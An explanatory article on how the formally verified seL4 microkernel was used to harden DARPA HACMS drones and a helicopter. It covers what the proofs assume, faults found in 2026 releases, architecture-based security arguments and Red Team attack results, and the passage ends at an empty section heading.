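# Gerwin Klein on formally verified software in practice: the DARPA HACMS vehicles and the later use of seL4

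## The article's argument and what is proved about the seL4 kernel

In February 2017 the Unmanned Little Bird (ULB), a full-size Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, flew a routine course over the hills near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its central mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the flight stayed safe and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

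The flight was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program in which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) aimed to keep real vehicles safe under cyber attack. The technology relied on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, with a computer checking the proof. Gerwin Klein led the proof of seL4, the small operating-system kernel at the centre of the work. In October 2018 he and five coauthors explained the approach in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article in Communications of the ACM. At the time, Klein worked for Data61, part of the Australian research agency CSIRO, and for UNSW Sydney. Proofcraft (2026), a verification company that leaders of the seL4 proof founded in 2021, lists him as its Chief Scientist.

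The claim is more modest than the title suggests. Most of the software on the vehicles carried no proof, and the authors say openly that their tools do not yet prove the security of a whole system. They claim that a proof about a small kernel can protect a much larger system, provided that the system's architecture is enough to enforce the security property in question, and that engineers can build such systems for less than traditional testing costs. The argument has four premises:

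1. The seL4 kernel provably isolates the programs that run on it: one can affect or read another only through channels that the system's policy allows.
2. A vehicle's key security properties can follow from this isolation plus the correct behaviour of a few small trusted parts.
3. Ordinary engineers can rebuild existing systems in this way at an acceptable cost.
4. Expert attackers tried to break the result and failed.

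The rest of the argument depends on isolation. Parts drawn in separate boxes on an architecture diagram, such as the camera and the cryptographic keys, are isolated only if something enforces the separation while the system runs.

### Microkernels and capabilities

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privilege over the hardware, so a fault in it can undo every protection built on top. Mainstream systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Gernot Heiser, one of Klein's coauthors, applies the rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes in *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) that such systems contain thousands of faults. A microkernel is smaller because it keeps only what must run with full privilege and leaves file systems, network code and device drivers to ordinary programs. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C and provides little beyond threads, address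 spaces, message passing, signals, interrupt delivery and access control.

Security engineers describe the gain in terms of the trusted computing base, the software that must work correctly for a given security property to hold. For example, a system may need to prevent its camera software from reading a cryptographic key. On ordinary Linux, the trusted computing base for that property includes the entire Linux kernel, but on a microkernel it can shrink to the microkernel and the few components that handle the key.

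seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability combines a reference to a kernel object with rights to use it, and a program can act only on objects for which it holds a capability. For example, a thread cannot stop another thread unless it has a capability to that thread's object. Capabilities also control memory. At start-up the kernel gives the first user program "Untyped" capabilities to all free memory, and a program that holds one can turn that memory into new objects such as threads or page tables. The kernel has no memory pool of its own that a hostile program could exhaust.

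### Functional correctness

The central theorem about seL4 is functional correctness: everything the C code can do is something its specification allows. The formal notion is refinement. A program C refines a program A if

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(A).

Klein, Andronick and colleagues illustrate the idea in an appendix to the article's preprint with a simplified version of the kernel's scheduler, the code that decides which thread runs next. The specification takes only a few lines to collect all active threads and switch to any one of them, or else to an idle thread. The efficient C version takes hundreds of lines across several functions. It makes a definite choice where the specification allows several, and the proof shows that this choice is always a permitted one.

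The team proves this piece by piece. Suppose an abstract state s and a concrete state s′ represent the same situation. For every result the C code can reach from s′, the specification must be able to reach a result from s, with matching return values and final states that again represent the same situation. If the C code can fail, the specification must be able to fail too, so proving that the specification never fails also proves that the code never fails. Together, these proofs give a theorem about the whole kernel that holds for any user program, including one an attacker wrote.

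Refinement guarantees only what the specification contains. A scheduler that ran one active thread forever would satisfy the few lines above, and so would one that chose its thread according to a secret. Heiser notes that functional correctness does not show that the specification is a good one, and that nobody can prove formally that it meets every informal expectation. But one can prove particular properties of the specification and then show that they hold for the code, as Klein's group and its collaborators did for isolation.

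A proof about the C code may also fail to hold for the compiled binary, because the compiler can contain bugs or interpret ambiguous C code differently than the proof assumes. For some processors, separate tools check that the binary matches the meaning the C code has in the proof, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base.

### Isolation as a theorem

Reasoning about thousands of individual capabilities is hard, so the security proofs use an access-control policy. This is a graph whose nodes are components and whose labelled edges show what one component is allowed to do to another, such as read its data or send it a message.

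In the article's example, two components, A and B, share a single endpoint, a kernel object through which messages pass. A holds a capability to send on the endpoint, and B holds one to receive from it. Neither has any further authority over the other.

Authority confinement means that no component can ever do more than the policy allows. The policy gives B no write access to A, so no sequence of system calls can give B that access. Formally, the graph of authorities extracted from the kernel's current state must be a subset of the policy graph, and every kernel call must preserve this relation.

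Integrity limits what a component can change. A can use the kernel to alter its own state, B's thread state (B may wake up if it was waiting) and B's message buffer. It cannot touch the rest of B's memory or anything belonging to a third component. The theorem is that if the current authorities lie within the policy, the kernel's internal invariants hold and the running thread belongs to A, then any kernel call changes the state only in ways that the policy allows A. A sequence of permitted changes is also permitted, so the result covers a run of any length. Refinement then transfers the result from the specification to the C code.

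The theorem does not cover what B does with the message. If B misreads a malformed message and corrupts its own data, the kernel's guarantee still holds. The argument therefore depends on trusted components as well as a kernel.

Confidentiality, the counterpart for reading, means that a component must not learn about another's data without permission. The proof for seL4 establishes a stronger property, intransitive noninterference, which means that a component can learn nothing about another component or its execution except along flows that the policy permits. "Intransitive" means that the policy can let information travel from one component to another through a third while forbidding the direct route. The proof covers hidden channels through data that the kernel stores, but not timing channels, in which one program infers something from how long operations take.

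Confidentiality also requires more of the system's designer. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, it holds between the kernel's scheduling domains, which are groups of threads that take turns on the processor, not between arbitrary threads. Until 2026, the schedule for those turns had to stay fixed for as long as the system ran, which Proofcraft concedes made the guarantee hard to use in practice. Proofcraft's new interface, in seL4 15.0.0, lets a system switch between several fixed schedules, so it can use longer turns while virtual machines start up and shorter ones afterwards.

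### What the proofs assume

All these theorems are conditional, and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of Arm assembly code must be correct, as must about 1,200 lines of start-up code that run before the kernel reaches its first consistent state. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. The model leaves out the caches and the processor's store of recent address translations, so the proofs assume that the kernel manages them properly and that doing so does not affect the kernel's own behaviour.

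The treatment of virtual memory depends on a set of conditions. The team proved each one, but the proof checker does not ensure that the set is complete, and the Foundation admits that human error is possible here. The confidentiality theorem covers only the information channels included in the model, and the Foundation knows that the model leaves some out.

The proof depends on many conditions, so a critic could say it proves little about a real aircraft. The Foundation replies that listing every assumption leaves only a few small pieces to trust, instead of many thousands of lines of code. Klein and coauthors add that developers can use explicit assumptions to decide where to concentrate their testing. Ordinary software also depends on correct hardware and cache handling, but usually nobody writes this down.

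seL4 16.0.0, released on 22 July 2026, put this reply to the test. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fault in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm processors (Armv7). A program can ask the kernel to perform cache operations on a page of memory, called a frame, for which it holds a capability. The kernel did not check whether the frame still had an address in the page tables. A program could map a frame, remove the page table that held the mapping, and then request a cache operation through the now stale capability. The processor would fault while executing the kernel, and the whole system would crash.

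The fault was present in every earlier version of seL4 and in verified configurations, meaning combinations of processor type and kernel options that the proofs cover. The Foundation rates it critical. According to the release notes, the proof did not exclude it because "cache maintenance operations are a verification assumption". In the formal model such an operation cannot disturb the kernel, so the missing check makes a difference only on a real processor. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but one of them was false for this operation.

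The reply still holds, though in a weaker form. The fault was in an area covered by the list of assumptions, so an auditor working from the list would have looked in the right place. But nobody fixed it until 2026, even though the Foundation reports a fairly high density of tests for machine interfaces such as caching. The published assumption, that cache management has no side effects if the kernel uses it correctly, is explicit but too coarse to test well. A tester would also need to know that correct use requires a frame that is still mapped.

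The episode also qualifies some of the project's own statements. In March 2026 Heiser wrote that verification rules out kernel exceptions and crashes. This is true only if the proof assumptions hold, which Heiser mentions separately. The Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and "small defects" in every class of unverified code, including in verified configurations. The first claim can stand if the machine interface counts as unverified, but "small" is the wrong word for a defect that causes a critical crash.

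An attacker could have used the crash to stop every component, but not to make one component read or overwrite another. To cause it, a program needed the authority to map frames and to map and unmap page tables. A component that held Untyped capabilities could have caused it. Systems built with CAmkES, the component platform of the HACMS vehicles, do not give their components those mapping capabilities, so a compromised component in one of them could not have triggered the crash.

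A less severe fault in the same release comes closer to contradicting isolation. When seL4 ran as a hypervisor on Arm, hosting whole operating systems in virtual machines, it failed to save and restore one processor register correctly when switching between threads. With the right timing, one guest system could overwrite the value that another was about to read. Integrity forbids changing another component's state in this way without authority. The fault also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that context switching works. The Foundation rates its severity as medium because the damage is limited to that register.

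The worst of the three faults affected only unverified configurations. On 64-bit x86 processors, a malicious virtual machine and the program that manages it could together run arbitrary code inside the kernel. The first security fix in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) was also for unverified x86 virtualisation code, where a fault could crash the kernel. Two releases are a small sample, but they are consistent with the view that the proofs keep out the kind of error they address. Extending the proofs to a new real-time version of the kernel also uncovered several of the issues that 16.0.0 fixed.

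The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover, including code in verified configurations. The Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

### Which proofs exist in 2026

The statement "seL4 is verified" is always incomplete. June Andronick, a coauthor of the 2018 article and Proofcraft's chief executive, warns users in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not give them a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel does not give them a secure system.

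The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, the proofs Proofcraft has completed since, and the list of binary proofs in *The seL4 verification project* by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group where seL4 began. A dash means none of these sources lists a completed proof.

| Processor and mode | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
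| 32-bit Arm (Armv7) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm as hypervisor | yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm as hypervisor | yes | yes (2025) | yes (August 2026) | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | yes (June 2026) | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | – | – | – |

The 64-bit Arm row matters most for the article's argument. The HACMS design runs Linux in a virtual machine and relies on seL4 to contain it, so the kernel must act as a hypervisor. According to the article, in 2018 the proofs for hypervisor mode stopped at functional correctness, and the isolation theorems applied to Armv7 without that mode. So seL4's isolation of components had not yet been fully proved for the kind of configuration the argument needs. The integrity proof of 2025 and the confidentiality proof of August 2026 supply the missing theorems for 64-bit Arm, subject to the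 usual assumptions and without a proof that the binary matches the C code.

The proofs have other gaps on every processor. They cover only a single core, though Klein's team at Proofcraft is extending them to a static multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. No verified configuration covers the hardware that restricts devices' access to memory, although engineers rely on that hardware to contain drivers inside a virtual machine.

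Timing raises two problems. First, a real-time system needs an upper limit on how long the kernel can take. The 2018 article counted an analysis of this limit among seL4's proofs, but Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis*, say the analysis was lost around 2017, when its software tool no longer had a maintainer and nobody had reliable figures for how long the processor's instructions take. They are rebuilding the analysis for RISC-V. Their first complete run gave a worst case of about 21 million processor cycles, but it used placeholder figures for the hardware, so the result indicates only the order of magnitude. The second problem is timing channels, and the kernel's developers are building a defence called time protection. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with time protection?*, described its verification as still under way in September.

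The kernel's start-up code is unverified in all configurations, although the developers once proved an earlier version correct down to a precise executable specification. A separate program, the initialiser, then creates the components and hands out their capabilities. The initialiser has a proof on Armv7, and Proofcraft has started one for 64-bit Arm.

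## How a vehicle's security is reduced to isolation

Isolation helps a vehicle's owner only if the properties the owner cares about follow from it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* shows how they can on the SMACCMcopter, the open quadcopter on which the HACMS air team developed its methods. The team made it more complex than a quadcopter needs to be so that it could stand in for the ULB.

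Both aircraft have two computers. The mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs payloads such as the camera, while the flight computer reads the sensors and controls the motors. An internal network connects the two computers. The quadcopter uses a CAN bus, a simple network also common in cars, and the helicopter uses a dedicated Ethernet.

### The quadcopter's mission computer

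The mission computer has to guarantee four properties:

1. Only correctly authenticated commands from the ground station reach the flight computer.
2. Cryptographic keys do not leak.
3. The flight computer receives no additional messages.
4. Untrusted payload software cannot influence how the vehicle flies.

The designers assume that an attacker may already control the camera, its drivers, the old payload software and all outside communication. They also assume that the cryptography is strong and correctly implemented, so nobody can guess the key.

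The software runs as separate components on seL4. The radio driver exchanges encrypted messages with the ground station. The crypto component holds the keys, decrypts and authenticates incoming messages, and forwards authorised commands to the CAN driver, which sends them to the flight computer. The camera software and the WiFi link run on Linux inside a virtual machine, whose only connection to the rest of the system carries image-recognition data to the crypto component for transmission to the ground.

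An attacker with complete control of the Linux machine can falsify the camera data, shut down the WiFi and send any bytes to the crypto component. They cannot read the keys, because the connection carries messages and gives no access to memory. They also cannot address the CAN driver, because the Linux machine has no capability for it and, by the kernel's authority confinement theorem, can never obtain one. A forged command would have to pass through the crypto component, which rejects anything without valid authentication. An attacker who took over the radio driver could drop or corrupt encrypted messages but not forge them.

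The crypto component is therefore the only one, besides the kernel, that Klein and coauthors say must still be trusted. Trusting only these two is enough against an attacker who starts in the Linux machine or on the radio, but not if the CAN driver is faulty or malicious from the start, because the driver handles commands after authentication and could send messages of its own. The preprint's diagram labels the components outside the Linux machine "critical" and "trusted".

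Nobody proved that the crypto component was correct. The HACMS programmers wrote it in a language that prevents memory errors, but a program without memory errors can still accept an improperly authenticated message.

### From diagram to kernel objects

This reasoning applies to the real vehicle only if the running software has the same boundaries as the diagram. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a single extra capability could open a path that the diagram does not show. CAmkES, the component platform, generates the whole configuration from a written description of the architecture.

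Each component gets at least one thread, an address space and a set of capabilities. Components can communicate in three ways:

- A remote procedure call (RPC) lets one component call a function in another, and CAmkES builds it from an endpoint.
- A dataport is memory that two components share, if necessary with writing allowed in only one direction.
- An event is a simple signal, which CAmkES builds from one of the kernel's notification objects.

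Developers write the code inside the components. CAmkES generates the "glue code" that packs and unpacks messages between them. It also generates a list, written in a language called capDL, of all initial objects and capabilities. The initialiser then creates everything on the list.

A code generator like this would normally be part of the trusted computing base, because a bug in it could affect every component. CAmkES avoids this by generating machine-checked proofs about its output for each system. One proof about the glue code shows that when a component calls a generated function f to run a function g in another component, the call has the same effect as calling g directly.

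Another proof groups the objects on the capDL list by component and draws an edge wherever an object in one group has authority over an object in another. It then shows that these edges match the ones between components in the architecture description. An analysis of which components can reach which others in the description therefore also holds for the list, and the kernel's theorems extend it to the running system.

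The authority proof matters more than the glue-code proofs for containing an attacker. In an exchange on the seL4 mailing list, Gernot Heiser and Klein (2021) said the glue-code proofs gave fairly little benefit for the effort. Glue code shares an address space with the component it serves, so the proofs assume that the component behaves well, and justifying that assumption requires at least a proof of memory safety. The glue-code proofs are more valuable when both components are verified. A Linux machine under attack cannot be assumed to behave well, but the authority proof does not depend on that assumption.

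Klein and coauthors admit three gaps:

- They had demonstrated the glue-code proof from end to end for only one RPC connector, though they expected dataports and events to be easier.
- They had proved a precise model of the initialiser, but not the program itself.
- The last step, from the architecture to the security of the whole system, remained an informal argument, like the one above about the attacker in the Linux machine.

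Later work has partly closed the gap in the initialiser. The standard initialiser that CAmkES uses still has a proof only for its model, according to the seL4 Foundation's *capDL Loader*. But Kocsis (2022), in *Verified Mapping of seL4CP Spec to CapDL*, reports that a later DARPA project, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), produced a verified initialiser that CAmkES systems can use. Kocsis recommends it only for finished products because its build process is slow.

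The seL4 Foundation's *Tutorial Overview* recommends Microkit, the simpler successor to CAmkES, for new projects. Microkit currently provides less assurance, partly because it runs only on the real-time version of the kernel, which does not yet have the isolation proofs. Trustworthy Systems' *Verifying seL4 Microkit-based systems* also lists the verified translation from a Microkit description to capDL as unfinished. The seL4 Foundation's *Tools, Frameworks & Languages* still advises using CAmkES when Microkit's kernel configurations do not meet a project's verification requirements.

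### Rebuilding the helicopter's software in four steps

The quadcopter's designers could choose an architecture to suit the argument, but the ULB already had one. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes the original mission software as 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. It was a single application, with no enforced boundary between the camera code and the code that sent commands to the flight computer. Boeing engineers rebuilt it in stages. Klein and coauthors present a simplified version of the work in four steps and call the method "seismic security retrofit", after the practice of strengthening old buildings against earthquakes.

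The engineers first moved the whole system, unchanged, into one virtual machine on seL4. A program called the virtual machine monitor manages the virtual hardware for Linux. The monitor is an isolated component, so if it fails, Linux fails with it but the rest of the system keeps running.

This step adds no security on its own. Isolation protects components from each other, and everything worth protecting is still in the same component as everything likely to be attacked, so someone who breaks into Linux gains as much as before. But the engineers now have a working system on seL4 and can start moving parts of it into separate components. If Linux controls a physical device directly, they also need hardware that restricts which memory the device can access, and the kernel proofs don't cover that hardware.

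In the second step, the engineers divided the software among several virtual machines. One handled communication with the ground station, another camera-based navigation, and a small separate component gave both access to the network. The divisions mostly follow the structure of the existing software, although a badly structured system may need a redesign. Connections between parts should allow only necessary communication. Smaller parts give stronger isolation, but they take more work to build and spend more time exchanging messages.

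In the third step, the engineers replaced some virtual machines with native components, which run directly on seL4 without Linux. They rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management functions this way, which removed a large amount of code an attacker might exploit and improved performance. They left the camera and WiFi software on Linux because the benefit of rewriting it didn't justify the effort.

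Finally, the engineers assessed the whole system by asking what an attacker could do from each component. The network component was ordinary C code and might have had exploitable bugs, but the traffic was encrypted, so an attacker there could inject or alter packets but not produce an authorised command. The engineers expected the camera's Linux system to have vulnerabilities, but an attacker there could at worst send false data to the mission manager, which checked the data it received.

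The quadcopter relies on the same kind of check, which is a weak point in the argument for both vehicles. The mission manager uses information from the camera, so isolation alone cannot guarantee that the camera software does not affect the flight. The mission manager must also reject false data that looks plausible, and nobody proved that it does.

The processor is another weak point, because the original mission computer used x86, which seL4's isolation theorems do not cover. Cofer and colleagues describe adding seL4 beneath the existing Linux system in the rebuild and mention no change of processor.

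Engineers still use the same sequence. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) include a project by the engineering company DornerWorks to run old satellite software in a virtual machine and move its applications out one at a time. The developers have a working system after each move, so they can launch a partly hardened satellite and continue hardening it later.

### Safer code, checked models and an unverified flight computer

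Isolation limits the damage from a bad component, but the trusted components still have to work. HACMS partners contributed tools for this. The software company Galois developed Ivory, a programming language that generates C code and prevents many common C errors. Ivory has no pointer arithmetic, null pointers or dynamic heap allocation, and every array has a fixed length. The team used it for all flight-control functions on the quadcopter and for critical control and communication functions on the ULB.

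Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota supplied tools for analysing models of the architecture. In one of them, AGREE, an engineer gives each component a contract that states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. AGREE then tries to prove that the system's contract follows from those of its components. If the proof fails, AGREE produces a scenario in which the system breaks its contract.

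The team applied AGREE to the protocol that lets several ground stations share control of the ULB. A station may be allowed to operate the camera but not to change the route, for example, and the vehicle must ignore messages that exceed the sender's permission. AGREE can verify this in the model, but it assumes that the smallest components meet their contracts, so engineers have to establish that by other means, such as testing.

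The other tool, Resolute, builds a structured argument from the model and updates the argument whenever the architecture changes. The claim that the vehicle executes only unmodified commands from the ground station requires evidence that the encryption algorithm is correct and a check that commands pass through decryption before anything executes them. Resolute performs the check by following the connections in the model. This automates part of the informal security argument, but the evidence about encryption still has to come from elsewhere.

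A program called Trusted Build then generated the final software from the model. Most of this program was unverified, so a bug in it could have produced a system that differed from the model the team had analysed.

The ULB's flight computer also ran an unverified operating system. The quadcopter used eChronos, a small real-time system with a formal proof, but the helicopter's hardware required VxWorks, a commercial product without one. In the final phase the engineers rewrote parts of the flight software in Ivory and kept VxWorks underneath. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer separates the flight computer from the outside world. But the flight computer reads its sensors directly, so an attacker who could feed them false signals would bypass the mission computer.

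### Limits of architecture-enforced security

The method covers only properties that the architecture can enforce. One example is "no unauthenticated command reaches the flight computer", which depends mainly on which components can communicate. The method does not cover "the aircraft never enters closed airspace", because that depends on the routes the software calculates, and isolating components does not make those calculations correct.

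Klein and coauthors expect the benefits to shrink if the architecture changes while the system runs, since the proofs about the system's connections start from a fixed description. They expect the same if a property depends on many trusted components or on very large ones. Engineers would then have to reason about how those components interact, including when they run at the same time. They suggest a library of verified building blocks, such as filters and monitors, as a first step towards loosening these limits.

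The CASE project built components of this kind. In *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (2022), Cofer, Amundson and colleagues describe a surveillance drone whose old route-planning software runs on Linux in a virtual machine. Filters pass on only well-formed messages and flight plans, and a monitor raises an alert if a plan enters a forbidden zone. A tool generates the code for these components from their contracts, with a proof that extends to the binary. The HACMS crypto component had no comparable proof. CASE also gave each component fixed time slots on the processor, so that a compromised component could not make the others miss their deadlines by taking too much processor time.

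Some limits of the HACMS team's approach are deliberate. Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorised user may send any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, because they consider it a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate military operator may do. They see no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity. CASE later offered a partial defence: the drone requests evidence about the ground station's software and ignores stations that fail the check. This can detect compromised software but not a disloyal operator.

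Radio jamming is also out of scope. An attacker can always jam the link or flood the receiver, so the team could not guarantee that commands would arrive. The team instead required the vehicle to reject unauthorised commands in all circumstances and to switch to a predefined behaviour if the link fails.

### Well-formed commands that cause a failure

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, argue that HACMS left out attacks that use valid commands. In these stealthy attacks, the command is well-formed, authenticated and permitted by the protocol, but harmful in the circumstances. For example, earlier researchers got the open-source autopilot ArduPilot to release a drone's parachute while the drone was climbing. According to ArduPilot's documentation, this must not happen, but the software did not check for it.

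A second example uses PX4, another open-source autopilot. A ground station can change the maximum pitch rate, which limits how fast the drone tilts forward or back. The default is 220 degrees per second, and PX4 accepts values up to 1,800. Earlier researchers found that a rate of 221 could crash the drone if two other control settings were also high. A third example is an attack that exploits confusion over the number of waypoints in a mission, which can make a drone follow parts of an old route.

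A monitor called DATUM, from the same research group, checks each command against rules about its order, its values and the state of the drone. On an ordinary drone, an attacker with full control of the operating system could send commands that bypass DATUM. Amorim and colleagues therefore use seL4 to separate the network software from the monitor and the autopilot. They designed the system to withstand an attacker who controls both the ground station and the drone's network drivers.

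They tested it in simulation on a route with 25 waypoints, and the autopilot processed 5,000 to 10,000 messages in each configuration. The table gives the average message delay and memory use.

| Configuration | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms, 39 MB | 1.0 ms, 90 MB |
| With seL4 isolation | 3.8 ms, 71 MB | 6.7 ms, 121 MB |
| With isolation and DATUM | 4.1 ms, 85 MB | 6.9 ms, 135 MB |

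Isolation accounts for most of the added delay, and DATUM adds about a quarter of a millisecond. PX4's delay rose almost sevenfold, but Amorim and colleagues report that the drone remained reliably controllable. They attribute much of the delay to the way their two virtual machines exchange data, which they expect to improve. In a separate test, they sent the messages from all three attacks to the monitor, and it detected each attack. They did not fly a physical drone. They built the system with Microkit and treat its isolation as proved, although it has not been proved yet.

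The monitor can stop only what its rules describe, and good rules are hard to write. For the pitch-rate attack, Amorim and colleagues suggest accepting a new maximum n only if

n ≤ (m₁ × P) × (m₂ × R) × (m₃ × F),

where P, R and F are other pitch-control settings and the m's are adjustable weights. PX4 sets F to zero by default, so this rule would reject every positive maximum on a drone with default settings. With positive weights, it would also allow a higher rate as the other settings rise, although the crash occurred when two of them were high. The example shows that DATUM can enforce a formula, but this formula would not make the drone safe.

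Rules can also block a command that a skilled operator needs. Amorim and colleagues give the example of an operator who breaks the rules by releasing the parachute to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. HACMS avoided this problem by leaving authorised users unrestricted. Engineers can relax DATUM's rules for expert operators, but an attacker who controls the ground station could then use the same exceptions.

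## What the Red Team attacked and what it found

The fourth premise of the article's argument is that expert attackers tried to break the rebuilt vehicles and failed. DARPA hired a Red Team for this, led by Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company. The security company Assured Information Security did most of the penetration testing, and the University of Oxford contributed expertise in formal verification. The team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is public, although the detailed findings are in separate assessment reports for the vehicles. The final report supports the premise for the formally verified components, but it also lists weaknesses that the developers' accounts leave out.

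### The rules of the tests

HACMS had three phases of 18 months each. *The HACMS program* (2017), by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the program for DARPA, describes how the Red Team assessed the vehicles. The team first had six weeks with the original vehicles. At the end of each phase, the developers had to deliver working vehicles again, and the team checked whether the vehicles still did their job and how hard they were to attack.

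The Red Team had the source code, the binaries, the design documents and the results of the developers' analyses. They also took part in design meetings, as Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. Real attackers rarely know so much, so a failed attack under these conditions is stronger evidence of security than one on a secret design.

The program also narrowed the test by assuming that the hardware worked correctly and by excluding radio jamming. At first it excluded attacks that need physical access too, because a remote attack can hit many vehicles at once, while a physical attack on the same scale takes far more resources. According to Draper Laboratory, the program decided early on to leave out many aspects of communications security.

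Cofer and colleagues call the Red Team "friendly adversaries". The team reported its findings to the developers, who used them in the next phase. After each phase, the team assessed only the upgraded parts of the software.

### The original vehicles

The Red Team had little trouble attacking the original vehicles. The attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its legitimate operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer cared more about making sure someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

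The Red Team broke into the ULB in less than an hour. Cofer and colleagues blame the breach on configuration and memory errors in third-party components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose. DARPA's *HACMS*, a later case study, adds that Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune. The attackers got into its computer system and easily moved on to the flight computer. Isolation is meant to stop attackers from moving from a weak entry point to a critical system in this way.

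### Phase 1: a quadcopter without seL4

The quadcopter that the Red Team attacked after Phase 1 had a single small processor and ran the eChronos operating system, not seL4, so its resistance to attack is no evidence about seL4. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* describes eChronos as a system for microcontrollers without memory protection.

The developers had instead replaced most of the software. The new system had about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code, including flight control and ground communication written in Ivory, the language that prevents memory errors. It also had a module to detect floods of messages. Some functions were still missing, including about a fifth of the original's GPS navigation. The developers proved three properties of the whole system:

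- The software is memory-safe.
- The quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks authentication.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter.

The Red Team had six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter by radio and failed. A penetration-testing expert at DARPA said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

The result is evidence for authentication and memory-safe code. It also means that seL4 deserves little credit for later versions' resistance to radio attacks, because the quadcopter had already resisted them without it. The HACMS publications do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their description of the hardware and software.

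While preparing a formal model, the Red Team found that even the new communication code was vulnerable to a replay attack in an early version. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. The repeated message is authentic, so a rule against unauthenticated messages does not stop it. The team then showed that its analysis tools could also find the attack, both in a model built by hand and in one extracted from the C code.

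Phase 1 only placed seL4 beneath the helicopter's existing Linux system. This step adds no security by itself, and Fisher and colleagues report no separate attack result for that version.

### Phase 2: attackers inside the Linux partition

seL4 arrived on the quadcopter in Phase 2, when the developers added the separate mission computer and confined the camera and WiFi software to a Linux partition. Trustworthy Systems dates the first successful demonstration to August 2015.

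Boeing's engineers set up the ULB in a similar way. They rewrote part of the mission software in Ivory and added components that authenticate messages and check what each ground station may do. The helicopter flew with this software in July 2015. Fisher and colleagues say the flight tests took place 18 months ahead of schedule and that the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

The Red Team again had six weeks and again failed to break into the vehicles remotely. This time the developers also gave the team root access (full administrator control) to the Linux partition, so the attackers could install any program without first finding a flaw in Linux. They still could not get out of the partition or disrupt either vehicle's operation. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera application, but the flight-critical functions kept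 working.

Phase 2 was the program's most direct test of isolation because the attackers started at the boundary between components. An attacker who can only use the radio may fail because of good authentication and never reach that boundary.

### Phase 3 and the flight of February 2017

In the last phase, the developers also considered attackers with some physical access to the vehicle or its parts, such as a disloyal maintenance worker or a dishonest supplier. Both vehicles received geofencing, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a defined area. On the ULB's flight computer, the engineers rewrote the outer control loops and the input and output code in Ivory.

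The flights of the final ULB included two prepared attacks. The first began with an infected device in the USB socket that normally holds a drive for recording flight data. Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins explains the attack in McKenna (2017), *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*. The helicopter can use its camera for guidance; for instance, the camera can lock on to a place on the ground and calculate its position so that the helicopter can circle above it. On the unprotected version, the virus spread from the data-logging software to the camera-control software and sent the camera a command to stow itself, which forced the helicopter to abandon its mission.

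In the rebuilt version, the data logger and the camera software each ran in their own partition with their own copy of Linux. The virus took over the data logger but could not spread further.

The second attack simulated a corrupt supplier. Malicious code inside the camera software tried to change the helicopter's waypoints to make it enter simulated forbidden airspace. This attack failed too. According to Klein and coauthors, the Red Team had root access to the camera's virtual machine and access to all code, documents, and external communication.

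The February 2017 flight near Mesa combined both kinds of attack on an autonomous route. The Federal Aviation Administration required the safety pilot on board. Klein and coauthors argue that something must have changed dramatically if the team was willing to attack a helicopter with a person inside. But the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous functions and fly by hand, so the risk was smaller than this suggests. The flight is good evidence that the developers trusted their work and that the system could contain these attacks in real conditions. It adds little to the search for unknown weaknesses in the six-week ground assessments.

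The final quadcopter demonstration compared two versions of the software. In McKenna's account, the attackers entered the unsecured version through an unprotected WiFi link and reached the Linux virtual machine that ran the camera software. They then exploited a memory-protection flaw to overwrite the encryption keys with their own. After that they could disrupt the video and take control from their own ground station. In the secured version they could still interfere with the camera but could not reach the keys or the flight controls.

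### Weaknesses in the final vehicles

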